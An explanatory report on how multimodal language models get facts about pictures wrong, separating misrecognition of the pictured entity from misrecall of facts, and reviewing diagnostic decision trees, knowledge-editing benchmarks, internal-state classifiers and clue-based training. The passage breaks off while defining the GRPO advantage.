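# Telling visual misrecognition from wrong factual recall in multimodal language models

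## Two ways to get a fact about a picture wrong

A multimodal language model takes pictures and text as input and writes text in reply. People often ask it for a fact that the picture does not contain. For example, someone might upload a photograph of the footballer Lionel Messi in a plain shirt and ask which club he plays for. The model has to identify Messi and then recall a fact about him that it learned in training. Researchers call this task knowledge-based visual question answering. They usually describe it as two hops, in which the model first recognizes the entity (a particular person, building, painting, brand or species) and then recalls the fact. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the hops by naming the entity in the question and counting how many wrong answers become correct.

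A model shown a picture of Messi and asked for his club might answer "Liverpool" instead of Inter Miami. It may have mistaken Messi for his Argentina team-mate Alexis Mac Allister and correctly given Mac Allister's club, or it may have identified Messi but attached the wrong club to him. This report calls the first error misrecognition, a term that also covers pictures in which the model cannot identify the entity at all, and the second misrecall. *MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair of players and clubs to introduce a benchmark for correcting the two errors separately, and calls misrecall "misreading".

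The two errors need different repairs. A model that misrecognises the photograph lacks the link from Messi's face to his name, though it may have every fact about his career stored correctly. If the model misrecalls a fact, it needs that fact corrected, or a better way to retrieve it if the correct version is already stored, and more photographs of Messi may not help.

### The three parts of a typical model

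Most multimodal models consist of three networks in a row. The vision encoder turns the image into a set of feature vectors, lists of numbers that each describe roughly one patch of the picture. The connector converts those vectors into the form that the language model accepts as input. The language model then reads the converted image vectors together with the words of the question and writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, write the chain compactly for LLaVA, a much-studied family of open models. In slightly lighter notation, with X for the image, T for the tokens of the question, g for the encoder, W for the connector and f for the language model, it runs:

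Z = g(X), H = W · Z, answer = f(H, T)

Z holds the image features, and H holds the same information as "image tokens", which the language model treats much as it treats words.

Connectors vary in design. LLaVA uses a linear layer or a small perceptron. BLIP-2, an older model that is still common in research on editing, uses a Q-Former, a small transformer that condenses the image features into a fixed number of vectors. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a more recent connector, a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of features into one image token. Extra connectors in the same model carry features from three depths of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model. Multimodal training of Qwen3-VL first updates only the connector, with the encoder and the language model frozen, and then trains all the parts together. So when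 that training begins, the language model already has its facts about Messi from text, and the connector has to learn to produce vectors that give access to them.

Recognising Messi depends on all of these parts. The encoder might blur the details that distinguish him from similar-looking men, the connector might lose those details in compression, or the language model might receive good features and still produce the wrong name. "Misrecognition" therefore describes the model's behaviour and does not imply that the vision encoder is at fault.

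Some models have no separate vision encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models in five sizes, four of which have a vision encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters. The fifth, the 12B model, instead uses a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters to feed raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model. According to *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), the early-to-middle layers of Gemma 4 12B behave as an implicit encoder, and the output depends strongly on the image positions up to layer 22. In a model like this, deciding whether to repair "the encoder" or "the language model" means deciding which layers of one network to repair.

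### How a language model recalls a fact

Researchers understand recall best in plain text. A transformer, the kind of network that nearly all language models use, is a stack of layers that each update a vector for every token. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each position separately. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) took prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-J completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and blocked parts of the computation to see how the predictions changed. They describe recall in three steps. First, early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the last token of its name. For "Messi", these would probably include football, Argentina and several clubs. Second,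 information about the relation, such as "plays for", moves to the final position of the prompt. Third, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's last token. They observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) had earlier placed factual associations in the MLPs of the middle layers, because editing a fact works best there, also at the subject's last token.

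Later work has complicated this account without overturning it. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, call it the canonical picture, but add that retrieval now looks like several mechanisms that act at the subject, the relation and the final position, and whose contributions add together. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that a single attribute usually takes several layers to compute, often with gaps between them, and that for most facts a second set of layers can do the same job. A fact may therefore not be stored in any single place. The roles of attention and MLPs may also depend on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in Qwen-based models,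 attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recall than the MLPs do, so results from GPT-2 may not carry over to Qwen3-VL.

When a photograph replaces the name, as in "Which club does this man play for?", the prompt has no "Messi" token for the early layers to enrich, so the identity has to come from the image tokens. If it emerges only in the late layers, few layers remain to recall the club. Cohen and colleagues give this as the reason a model sometimes recognises an entity but fails to recall facts about it.

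### Why the final answer is not enough

Zhang and colleagues give the two hops a notation that makes the diagnostic problem easy to see. An image-entity binding, (i, e), links an image i to the entity e that it shows. An entity fact, (s, r, o), consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Where the entity in the picture is the subject of the fact, the two combine:

(i, e) × (s, r, o) = (i, r, o), where e = s

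Readers who have used a database will recognise a join: match two tables on a shared column, then drop the column. With the photograph of Messi it goes

(photo, Messi) × (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami) = (photo, plays for, Inter Miami).

The person who asks about the photograph sees only the right-hand side. It omits the shared term, the identity, so they can't tell from the result what the identity was. Four combinations show the consequence.

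| Entity the model takes the photo to show | Club the model gives for that entity | Answer | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messi | Inter Miami | Inter Miami | both hops right |
| Mac Allister | Liverpool | Liverpool | misrecognition |
| Messi | Liverpool | Liverpool | misrecall |
| Mac Allister | Inter Miami | Inter Miami | two faults that cancel |

The two wrong answers are the same word, and so are the two right answers, although one of the right answers rests on a mistaken identity and a false fact. A careless correction can produce that last row. As Zhang and colleagues point out, someone could "fix" the answer about the photograph by teaching the model that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami, and a test that checks only the final answer would score this as a success.

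A model that misrecognises an entity can also give a right answer without making a second error. For example, a model that confuses Messi with Mac Allister can still correctly answer that the man in the picture has represented Argentina. How often this happens must depend on the relation. There are few countries, languages and continents, so many entities share each one, but two people rarely share a spouse or an exact date of birth. A model is also presumably more likely to confuse things that resemble each other, and such things tend to have attributes in common. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that mistook the Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City. When asked which country the complex is in, the model replied "In Beijing". If it had answered "China", it would have been right despite not recognising the building.

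A model can also answer correctly by luck, without identifying the person, when the picture contains hints. Cohen and colleagues found that models answered questions about some entities better from a picture than from a name, and attributed this to such hints. For example, a player in a French national shirt probably speaks French, whoever he is. They had filtered out questions that the image alone could answer, but they concede that the filter is imperfect. This is also why Messi wears a plain shirt in the example, since an Inter Miami shirt would let the model answer the club question by reading the badge.

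### Two kinds of misrecall

When the model identifies Messi but gets his club wrong, asking "Which club does Lionel Messi play for?" narrows down the cause. This entity-explicit version of the question replaces "this man" with his name. If the model now answers Inter Miami, it had the fact but did not retrieve it from the picture, which is failed access. If the answer is still wrong, the model has either a wrong fact about Messi or none. Vo and colleagues, who keep the image when they add the name, call the first outcome an "unrecallable fact" and the second an "unknown fact".

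The entity-explicit question cannot distinguish the two errors by itself, because naming the person can correct either one. A model that mistook Messi for Mac Allister will answer correctly once the question names Messi, and so will a model that recognised Messi but failed to recall his club when shown his picture. Separating the two cases also requires an identity probe, which can be as simple as asking who is in the picture.

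"Wrong or missing" covers several cases. The model may have learned a fact that is no longer true. For example, "Barcelona" was the correct answer for Messi's club until 2021. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) treats recalling such facts as choosing among several objects, each valid for its own time, with a date in the prompt determining which one applies. The model may also have stored the fact but be unable to recall it, even when asked in text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes the same distinction between missing and inaccessible knowledge for text-only questions, and attributes more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failures of recall. The frontier models in that study could not directly recall 26–34% of the facts, a share that fell to 11–12% when they reasoned before answering. A wrong answer to the entity-explicit question is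 therefore decent evidence that the model will not produce the fact under that wording, but weaker evidence that the fact is absent.

Vo and colleagues give a similar caution about their own labels, which they call operational, meaning that the labels record how a model did on a particular set of tests. A model can pass the recognition test but still represent the entity too coarsely to answer the factual question that follows. The error then counts as misrecall, although poor recognition contributed to it.

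### A worked count

These figures are invented to show how the categories fit together. A model sees 100 pictures and answers one factual question about each. An identity probe shows that it recognises the entity in 60, and it answers 42 of those 60 correctly. Of the 40 it does not recognise, it gets 4 right by luck. That leaves 36 misrecognition errors and 18 misrecall errors. The experimenter then repeats the 54 failed questions with the entity's name written in, which corrects 30 of the misrecognition errors and 8 of the misrecall errors.

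| | Entity recognised | Entity not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the picture | 42 | 4 |
| Wrong from the picture, right with the name | 8 | 30 |
| Wrong both ways | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Of the 54 errors, 36 (66.7%) are misrecognition and 18 (33.3%) are misrecall. The misrecall errors include 8 cases of failed access (14.8% of all errors) and 10 of a wrong or missing fact (18.5%).

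Shortcuts give misleading results even on data this tidy. If the experimenter had skipped the identity probe and counted every error that the model corrected when given the name as a recognition failure, the count would have been 38. That is close to the true 36 only by coincidence, because the 38 include 8 pictures that the model recognised and leave out 6 that it did not. Accuracy on the original questions is also misleading, because the model gave 4 of its 46 right answers without recognising the picture.

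For the 6 pictures in the bottom right cell, the model does not recognise the entity and cannot give the fact even when told the name. A scheme that checks recognition first will classify them as misrecognition, which is reasonable, but better recognition alone probably would not fix the model's answers.

Perfect recognition would not necessarily fix all 30 of the others either. If the model would also correctly answer the 42 questions it got right from recognised pictures when given the name, then it has the fact for 50 recognised pictures and answers correctly from the picture for 42 of them, or 84%. At the same rate, perfect recognition would fix about 25 of the 30. Answering from a name in the text is easier for the model than answering from a recognised picture, so the number of errors fixed by supplying the name is better read as an upper limit on what perfect recognition would fix.

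### Changing what a model knows

Once people have found the fault, they can try to correct it through knowledge editing, which means changing one piece of a trained model's knowledge, such as which club a footballer plays for, instead of retraining the whole model. Knowledge editing began with text-only language models. *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) extended it to models that take images and introduced MMEdit, the first benchmark for editing such models.

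They also carried over the three standard criteria. Here f(i, x; θ) is the answer that a model with parameters θ gives to image i and question x, and θ′ is the parameters after an edit whose target answer is y′. Reliability is the share of edits that work on the input used for the edit, so that f(i, x; θ′) = y′. Generality is the share of variations on that input for which the edited model gives the same answer as on the input itself. For a rephrased question z, this means f(i, z; θ′) = f(i, x; θ′), and for another suitable image j, it means f(j, x; θ′) = f(i, x; θ′). Locality is the share of unrelated inputs whose answers do not change, so that f(·; θ′) = f(·; θ). Because locality compares the edited model's answers with the original model's answers and not with the correct ones, a wrong answer that the edit leaves unchanged counts as a success.

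Suppose an edit changes the model's answer to "Who is this?" for the photograph of Messi from "Mac Allister" to "Messi". The edit is reliable if that photograph now yields "Messi". It is general if "Name this player" and other photographs of him do too, and local if the model's answers about pictures of other players, and to questions with no picture, stay the same. Zhang and colleagues add a fourth criterion, consistency, which tests whether an edit to the binding or to the fact carries over to the answers to other questions that depend on it. After this edit, the model should answer "Inter Miami" when asked for the man's club. An edit could meet all three older criteria and fail this one if the model has learned to say "Messi" when asked who the man is but still answers other questions about him as if he were Mac Allister.

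Four editing methods recur in this literature. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the edit examples, usually in one chosen part of the model; Cheng and colleagues tuned either the last layer of the language model or the Q-Former on the visual side. MEND trains an auxiliary network to turn the fine-tuning gradient for a single example into a more local change of the weights. SERAC leaves the original weights unchanged and stores edits in a memory. A small classifier decides whether a new question falls under a stored edit, and if it does, a second model answers. IKE (in-context knowledge editing) also leaves the weights unchanged, and places the new fact in the prompt with worked examples of how to apply it. None of the four, as originally designed for text, distinguishes a binding from a fact. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge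 Editing*, argue that this is a gap, since the two kinds of knowledge may depend on different components and layers.

MMEdit had two tasks, visual question answering and image captioning, with 2,093 and 1,000 test edits respectively. Cheng and colleagues took the edits from questions and captions on which BLIP-2 did badly, had a language model rephrase the questions, and used an image generator to make the alternative pictures. They saw that a wrong output could come from the visual side, the language side or both, and they tried editing each. On BLIP-2, MEND reached a reliability of 99.4% in the language module but only 65.2% in the vision module. That gap shows that a method designed for language models works more easily in the language module. It doesn't show where the errors came from, because the target of an MMEdit edit is a string of output text, and MMEdit doesn't separately record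 which entity the model took the picture to show.

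## Sorting errors with a sequence of test questions

In *Does It Fail to See or Fail to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked each model a fixed sequence of questions, including the identity probe that MMEdit lacks, and sorted every example by the answers. Their scheme follows the two-hop account of recall from images in *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025).

The tests covered four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B. These are small by current standards, and none reasons at length before answering. Models that do may have a different mix of error types.

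### The decision tree

For the photograph of Messi, the sequence starts with a recognition test. The experimenter asks "Is the person in the image Lionel Messi?" and then repeats the question with three other names, chosen at random from entities of the same subtype (for an image of a mammal, three other mammals). The model passes only if it answers yes to the true name and no to all three distractors.

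If the model fails, the next question is whether it does not know the entity or the picture is too poor to show it. The source datasets contain only good pictures, so Vo and colleagues degraded pictures that the model had recognised. They added blur, noise, JPEG compression and downsampling in up to four steps of increasing severity and repeated the recognition test after each step. The first version that the model failed to recognise counted as a "visual-evidence failure". Pictures that the model still recognised after the fourth step stayed in the recognised group. This procedure guarantees that the model knew the entity before the damage, but Vo and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover problems in real photographs such as cropping, odd angles or objects in the way.

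If the model recognises the entity, the next step in the tree is the factual question. If the model gives the wrong club for the man in the picture, the experimenter asks the entity-explicit question with the picture still in the prompt, and uses the second reply to choose between the last two labels.

| Label in the paper | Recognition test | Answer from the picture | Answer with the name | Diagnosis |
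|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | failed | not considered | not considered | misrecognition |
| Visual-evidence failure | passed until the damage | not considered | not considered | misrecognition caused by the image |
| Success | passed | right | not needed | no error |
| Unrecallable fact | passed | wrong | right | failed access |
| Unknown fact | passed | wrong | wrong | wrong or missing fact |

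Vo and colleagues sampled 6,300 questions from PopVQA, which Cohen and colleagues built to separate recognition from question answering, and 4,400 from the part of Encyclopedic VQA that uses iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. PopVQA covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. Vo and colleagues removed yes/no questions and questions that offer a choice with "or", since a model can often guess those. Then they replaced each picture with a white canvas and dropped every question that any model still answered correctly. This left 4,863 PopVQA questions (77% of the sample) and 2,116 iNaturalist questions (48%).

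The blank-image filter removes questions that a model can answer from the wording alone. It doesn't remove questions that a model can answer from a visual hint, because the blank white image doesn't contain the hint. For example, PopVQA includes a question about which instrument the singer Hunter Hayes plays. A model that had never heard of him could answer it from a photograph of him holding a guitar.

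Grading is another source of noise. Where exact matching was not enough, a small text-only model, Llama 3 8B, compared the answers with the reference answers. Many reference answers are a single name or country, but some for species are phrases such as "visual and auditory elements" (how a grasshopper wards off predators, besides using chemicals). A grader of that size may well reject a reasonable paraphrase. If it does so twice, the example is classified as "unknown fact" even though the tested model knew the answer.

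### What the yes/no test lets through

Vo and colleagues first tested recognition with open questions such as "What is the plant in the image?" but found the replies hard to evaluate. For a picture of a sweet cherry, for example, "a cherry tree" could be judged correct or too vague. Yes/no questions avoid this problem. Their best-known weakness is that guessing works half the time, which the distractors address. A model that guesses all four answers at random passes once in 16 attempts on average, and a model that always gives the same answer never passes.

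But the recognition test supplies the name. A model may be able to confirm that a photograph shows Messi yet fail to name him when asked who the man is. The tree counts this as recognition, so if the model then gets his club wrong from the picture and right from his name, the tree classes the error as an "unrecallable fact". An open naming question would have classed the same error as misrecognition. Both labels are defensible, since the model does hold some link between the face and the name. The naming question seems more relevant to choosing a repair, though, because a person who asks about "this man" does not supply the name either. The "unrecallable fact" group therefore contains an unknown number of cases in which the model could not have named the entity.

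The distractors are also easy to reject. The model from the earlier example, which misidentifies Messi as Alexis Mac Allister, would probably answer no to three random celebrities. It could well answer yes to "Lionel Messi" if it has trouble telling the two men apart. The test would expose this confusion only if the random draw included Mac Allister, which will rarely happen with a large pool of names.

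The problem is worse when a name describes the thing it names, as with the Horse Lubber Grasshopper and the Temple Tree Frog in the iNaturalist questions, or the painting *Girl in a Blue Dress* in PopVQA. A model that can tell a grasshopper from a beetle or a moth might say yes to "Horse Lubber Grasshopper" and no to three other insects without recognizing the species.

The test can also fail a model that recognises the entity, because the model has to answer all four yes/no questions correctly. If it answers each one correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will still fail in about 19% of cases. A model trained to decline to identify people from their faces would also fail, even if its internal states represent them well. Using distractors that resemble the true entity and adding an open naming question would catch the confusions that random names miss, but would also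 bring back the grading problem.

The order of the tests has a further consequence. The tree checks recognition before it looks at the answer, so it counts a right answer about an unrecognised entity as "unknown entity" and not as a success. The paper's formal model has no place for such answers. It writes the probability of a wrong answer to a picture and question as a sum over the four failure types:

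P(wrong) = P(visual-evidence failure) + P(unknown entity) + P(unknown fact) + P(unrecallable fact)

This holds only if each failure type always produces a wrong answer, which Vo and colleagues state as an assumption. A model that fails to recognise the Mukden Palace but correctly places it in China violates this assumption. In the previous section's invented example of 100 pictures, the tree would count 40 unknown entities and 42 successes, although the model made 36 misrecognition errors and gave 46 right answers. The blank-image filter reduces the real discrepancy by removing the easiest guesses, but the "success" share still somewhat understates accuracy.

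### How often each outcome occurred

The shares below are percentages of all examples, including those the models answered correctly. They leave out the damaged pictures, whose number the experimenters chose. Each range runs from the lowest of the four models to the highest.

| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
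| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Success, best model | 34.9% (Gemma) | 20.8% (Llama) |

The figures are higher as shares of errors. Gemma succeeded on 34.9% of PopVQA examples and failed on 65.1%, and unknown facts make up about 57% of the failures. The ranges also limit how many failures can be misrecognition, because the outcomes add up to 100%. At least 36.8% of all examples are unknown facts and at least 14.4% are unrecallable facts, so at most 13.9% are unknown entities, or about a fifth of the failures.

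Taken at face value, the tree's labels show more misrecall than misrecognition. The two kinds of fact failure together outnumber unknown entities by more than two to one for every model on both datasets. A stricter recognition test could narrow this gap. In the extreme case, every "unrecallable fact" would really be a picture the model could not have named. Unknown facts would still be the larger group on iNaturalist, where they make up at least 50.7% of examples and the other two groups together make up at most 47.7%. On PopVQA, the order could reverse for some models.

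The "unknown fact" share is the most reliable number in the table because it depends little on the recognition test. The grader rejected the model's answers to these examples even when the question named the entity, so better recognition alone would not have fixed them. The share is less informative about whether the model recognised the entity, especially on iNaturalist. The models fail the recognition test there about as often as they do on celebrities and landmarks, which is surprising because species such as chitons and tree frogs should be harder to recognise. Easy distractors and descriptive names might have made the test easier to pass. If so, in many of the iNaturalist examples under "unknown fact", the model can't identify the species and doesn't know the fact either.

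A smaller uncertainty is that the entity-explicit question, as used here, may miss some facts the model knows, because the prompt still includes the photograph. If the model would answer correctly from text alone but answers incorrectly with the photograph, its error is also classified as "unknown fact".

### Predicting the outcome from internal states

The tree requires several extra questions and the entity's true name, which nobody has when a real user uploads a picture. Vo and colleagues therefore tried to predict the tree's result from the model's internal state after it has read the picture and question but before it starts answering. They trained one small classifier for each of the four decisions, using only examples that had reached that decision.

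The most useful inputs were the vector at the last image token and the vectors at the last eight tokens of the prompt, in both cases taken from four layers in the upper part of the language model. The image token has already passed through most of the language model by those layers, so an accurate prediction from it doesn't show that the vision encoder holds the same information.

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), multiplied by 100. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of that class that the classifier flags. The area summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100, while random guessing scores the percentage of cases that belong to the target class, so a score is hard to interpret without that baseline. The table gives the highest average over the four models among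 the inputs taken before the answer.

| Decision | Best input | Score | Random baseline as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised or not | last image token | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Unknown entity or damaged picture | last image token | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong, once recognised | last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | last eight prompt tokens | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The recognition score is 86.7, but guessing already gets 74.5. The tree's "not recognised" class also includes the pictures that the experimenters damaged, and the second row shows that damage is very easy to detect. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that 74.5% of the examples are recognised, undamaged pictures and that the other 25.5% divide equally into unknown entities and damaged pictures. If a classifier detected the damage perfectly and guessed about everything else, 74.5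 out of every 87.25 remaining pictures would be recognised ones, and its score would be about 85. On average, then, 86.7 is weak evidence that the image token reveals whether the model knows the entity.

The scores behind this average vary widely between models. For Qwen2.5 the classifier scored 91.3 against a baseline of 71.0, and for Llama 86.1 against 66.3. Both scores are several points above what damage detection alone would give. For Qwen3 it scored 81.4 against a baseline of 82.1, which is no better than guessing. When the input instead combined attention weights with the last eight tokens, the classifier scored 87.1 for Qwen3.

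The baselines also imply that, with the damaged pictures set aside, Qwen3 failed the recognition test on about 10% of the original pictures across the two datasets, Gemma on 12%, Qwen2.5 on 17% and Llama on 20%.

Predicting whether the answer will be right works better relative to chance, with a score of 62.7, more than twice the baseline. That also beats the best classifier trained on the finished answer, which reached 56.2. The last image token yields only 36.0 on this decision. This is expected when the prompt puts the picture first, because these language models process tokens from left to right and the vector at an image token can't contain anything about a question that comes later.

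The last decision matters most for choosing between two ways of repairing recall, and by the printed figures the classifier fails at it. A score of 53.5 against 49.8 would mean that the internal state before the answer carries almost no information about whether the model lacks the fact or merely fails to retrieve it.

However, the printed baselines for this decision and for the damaged-picture decision look swapped. Vo and colleagues deliberately made the number of damaged pictures equal to the number of unknown entities, so guessing should score about 50 on the damaged-picture decision, not 31.4. Unknown facts outnumber unrecallable facts by nearly two to one or more, so guessing at the rarer class should score around a third, not 49.8. The image-token classifier's score of 33.2 at telling the two kinds of fact failure apart also suggests a swap, because it is far below a baseline of 49.8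 but slightly above one of 31.4. If the two figures are swapped, the comparison becomes 53.5 against 31.4, and the internal states do carry some signal.

Even on that more generous reading, the classifier can't sort individual errors reliably. A score of 53.5 means, very roughly, that it is right half the time when it flags a case. Anyone who needs to know whether a particular error is failed access or a missing fact should ask the question again with the name in it.

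Other work suggests that a better classifier may be possible. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found that a model's internal states show distinct patterns when it fails to link a pictured entity to facts it knows. The two results are compatible, since patterns can differ clearly on average and still overlap too much to classify individual cases. The labels may also be part of the problem. If the "unrecallable fact" group mixes real failures of access with entities that the model could not have named, the classifier is learning a category with no single internal signature.

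Vo and colleagues also trained the classifiers on PopVQA and tested them on iNaturalist. The damage classifier scored highest, at 84.9, while the two factual classifiers fell to 51.9 and 50.8. The recognition classifier scored 74.7, but this score is hard to interpret without a baseline for iNaturalist alone, because guessing scored 74.5 on the two datasets together.

### Routing each question to a repair

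If the predicted error types correspond to different faults, each should respond to its own repair. Vo and colleagues tested this by having the classifiers choose one of five actions for each question. When the predicted outcome was success, they kept the model's original answer. Otherwise they asked GPT-5 for help and ran the original model again:

- For a visual-evidence failure, GPT-5 generated a clearer version of the picture.
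- For an unknown entity, GPT-5 named the entity in the picture and described it in a sentence or two.
- For an unrecallable fact, GPT-5 identified the entity and rewrote the question with its name, adding no other facts.
- For an unknown fact, the original model named the entity itself. GPT-5 then received that name and the question, without the picture, and supplied one to three relevant facts.

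Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points.

| Model | PopVQA, before and after | iNaturalist, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 31.0% → 63.9% | 10.1% → 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.5% → 62.3% | 4.8% → 39.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30.1% → 64.3% | 6.3% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 21.9% → 55.1% | 12.1% → 45.5% |

These gains are large, but much of the help nearly gave away the answer. If the question is about Messi's club and GPT-5 states that Messi plays for Inter Miami, the model only has to copy the club's name. The unknown-fact branch contributed most of all to the improvement, and it mainly measures how many of the facts GPT-5 can recall.

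Vo and colleagues defend the tree by pointing out that the branches other than factual lookup often supplied 40–60% of the gain, although they received weaker help. This shows that factual lookup did not produce all of the gain, but it is less convincing as evidence that the diagnoses were right, because two of those branches provide nearly the same help. Whether the classifiers predict an unknown entity or an unrecallable fact, the model gets a name that GPT-5 worked out from the picture. If the model misrecognised Messi and the classifiers chose the wrong one of these two branches, the model would still get the name "Lionel Messi" and could then answer correctly.

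Misrouting of this kind must have been common, because when Vo and colleagues combined the four classifiers to predict all five outcomes, the average score was only 49.2. A single classifier trained to choose among the five directly scored 41.2, so splitting the problem into stages helps, but the diagnosis is still far from reliable. Gains above 30 points from a router this inaccurate suggest that the help was useful even where the diagnosis was wrong.

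The unknown-fact branch also depends on the model naming the entity in answer to an open question, which the recognition test did not require. If a model confirms "Lionel Messi" in the yes/no test but calls him Mac Allister when asked for a name, it will pass the wrong name to GPT-5, which will return facts about Mac Allister. Comparing the names produced at this step with the yes/no results would show how many "recognised" entities the models could name.

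The experiment doesn't compare targeted help with untargeted help. One control would have GPT-5 supply a name and relevant facts for every question, and another would assign the same repairs at random. If either worked as well, the tree would add nothing to the accuracy, though it might still save some calls to GPT-5.

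## What reasoning models show about recognition errors

Unlike the four models that Vo and colleagues tested, many current models reason at length before answering, and their written reasoning often includes who or what they identify in the picture. A model that answers "Liverpool" to the question about Messi's club might have written "this looks like Alexis Mac Allister" a few lines earlier. The reasoning can then serve as an identity probe without an extra question.

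Min and colleagues used it this way on four reasoning models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. Each model answered the 1,257 test questions of ViQuAE, a dataset of factual questions that refer to an entity only through its picture. The researchers then gave a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, every wrong response, including the reasoning, along with the true entity. The judge classified whether the model had settled on that entity, a different one or none.

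On average across the four models, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the entity for another. When Min and colleagues replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of these questions correctly. Out of 100 errors, about 65 are therefore misrecognitions that giving the name corrects, and 11 or 12 are misrecognitions that it does not. In the other 24 or so, the model identified the entity but got the fact wrong. Min and colleagues do not report how many of those the name would have corrected, so their figures do not show how often the model failed to access a fact it had stored and how often the stored fact was wrong or missing.

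A model's written reasoning shows which identity it was working with when it gave an answer, while a yes/no test shows only that it accepts the right name when offered it. But written reasoning is an incomplete record, and a model may write one name while relying on something else in the picture. The paper also reports only two classes, although the judge had three options, and doesn't explain how it counted responses that settled on no entity.

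The 84.9% probably overstates how much the name helps. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so a second attempt at the unchanged question would also have corrected some wrong answers. Repeating the failed questions with the picture would have shown how many.

Misrecognition also seems to be more common on ViQuAE than the errors suggest. Qwen3.5-9B answered 55.9% of the factual questions correctly but, when asked directly, named the entity in only 41.6% of the same pictures. In at least 14% of cases, it gave the right fact but not the name. Some naming questions may have more than one reasonable answer, which would explain part of the gap. In the remaining cases, the model presumably used the wording of the question or a hint in the picture.

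### Distinctive details and general descriptions

Min and colleagues then looked at what distinguishes reasoning that reaches the right entity. In one example, a model is shown an aerial view of a campus with a large white dome. It reasons that a brick campus with a domed stadium suggests the American Midwest, and answers "University of Northern Iowa". A successful attempt on the same picture identifies the stadium as the Carrier Dome and concludes that the campus is Syracuse University. Min and colleagues use the term "entity-recall clue" for a distinctive visual feature, like this dome, that helps the model recall the entity.

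To test whether clues lead to correct answers, the researchers inserted them into the models' reasoning. They started with 4,056 naming questions about pictures from ViQuAE and PopVQA, and kept those that a model answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that had ended in a wrong name and found the first wrong candidate in it. They inserted a clue, a general description of the picture, or nothing just before or just after that candidate. The model then continued from that point eight times.

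The table shows the change in recognition accuracy, in percentage points, compared with inserting nothing.

| Inserted text | Before the first wrong name | After the first wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-recall clue | +13.3 | +7.2 |
| General description | +2.1 | −0.7 |

The clue helped at both positions in all four models, even after the model had written down a wrong name. More description did not help at that point.

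This suggests that some misrecognition is a failure to use knowledge the model has. The model had named each of these entities correctly at least once, so it had some link from the image to the name. The clue did not contain the name, and the model's weights did not change. The failure resembles failed access, but it happens one hop earlier, when the model tries to get from the image to the entity and does not succeed on every attempt.

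The result is weaker evidence about misrecognition in general, because the selection left out every entity that a model never named in eight attempts, and missing knowledge would be most likely among those entities. A single success in eight attempts can also be a lucky guess.

It is also unclear whether the models had overlooked the clues or could not see them. One clue is a pair of keys in a painting, which identifies Saint Peter. A model that receives the sentence "two keys lie beside the seated man" no longer has to find the keys in the image. Its improvement shows that it associates keys with Saint Peter, but it might have been unable to make out the keys itself. Replacing the sentence with an enlarged crop of the keys would help to separate these cases.

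The selection of the clues favours them too. GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, proposed them after seeing the picture and the right answer. GPT-6 Luna then kept only those that were visible in the picture, did not give away the name, and let it name the entity without the picture. Since a strong model could already identify the entity from the text of each surviving clue, it is not surprising that the clues help more than a general description, though the size of the gap is still informative.

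### Training a model to find clues

If models overlook clues that they could use, training them to look for clues should improve recognition. Min and colleagues tested this with a method they call ClueRL. It extends GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from the differences between its attempts. Attempt i receives a reward rᵢ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is the distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

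Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

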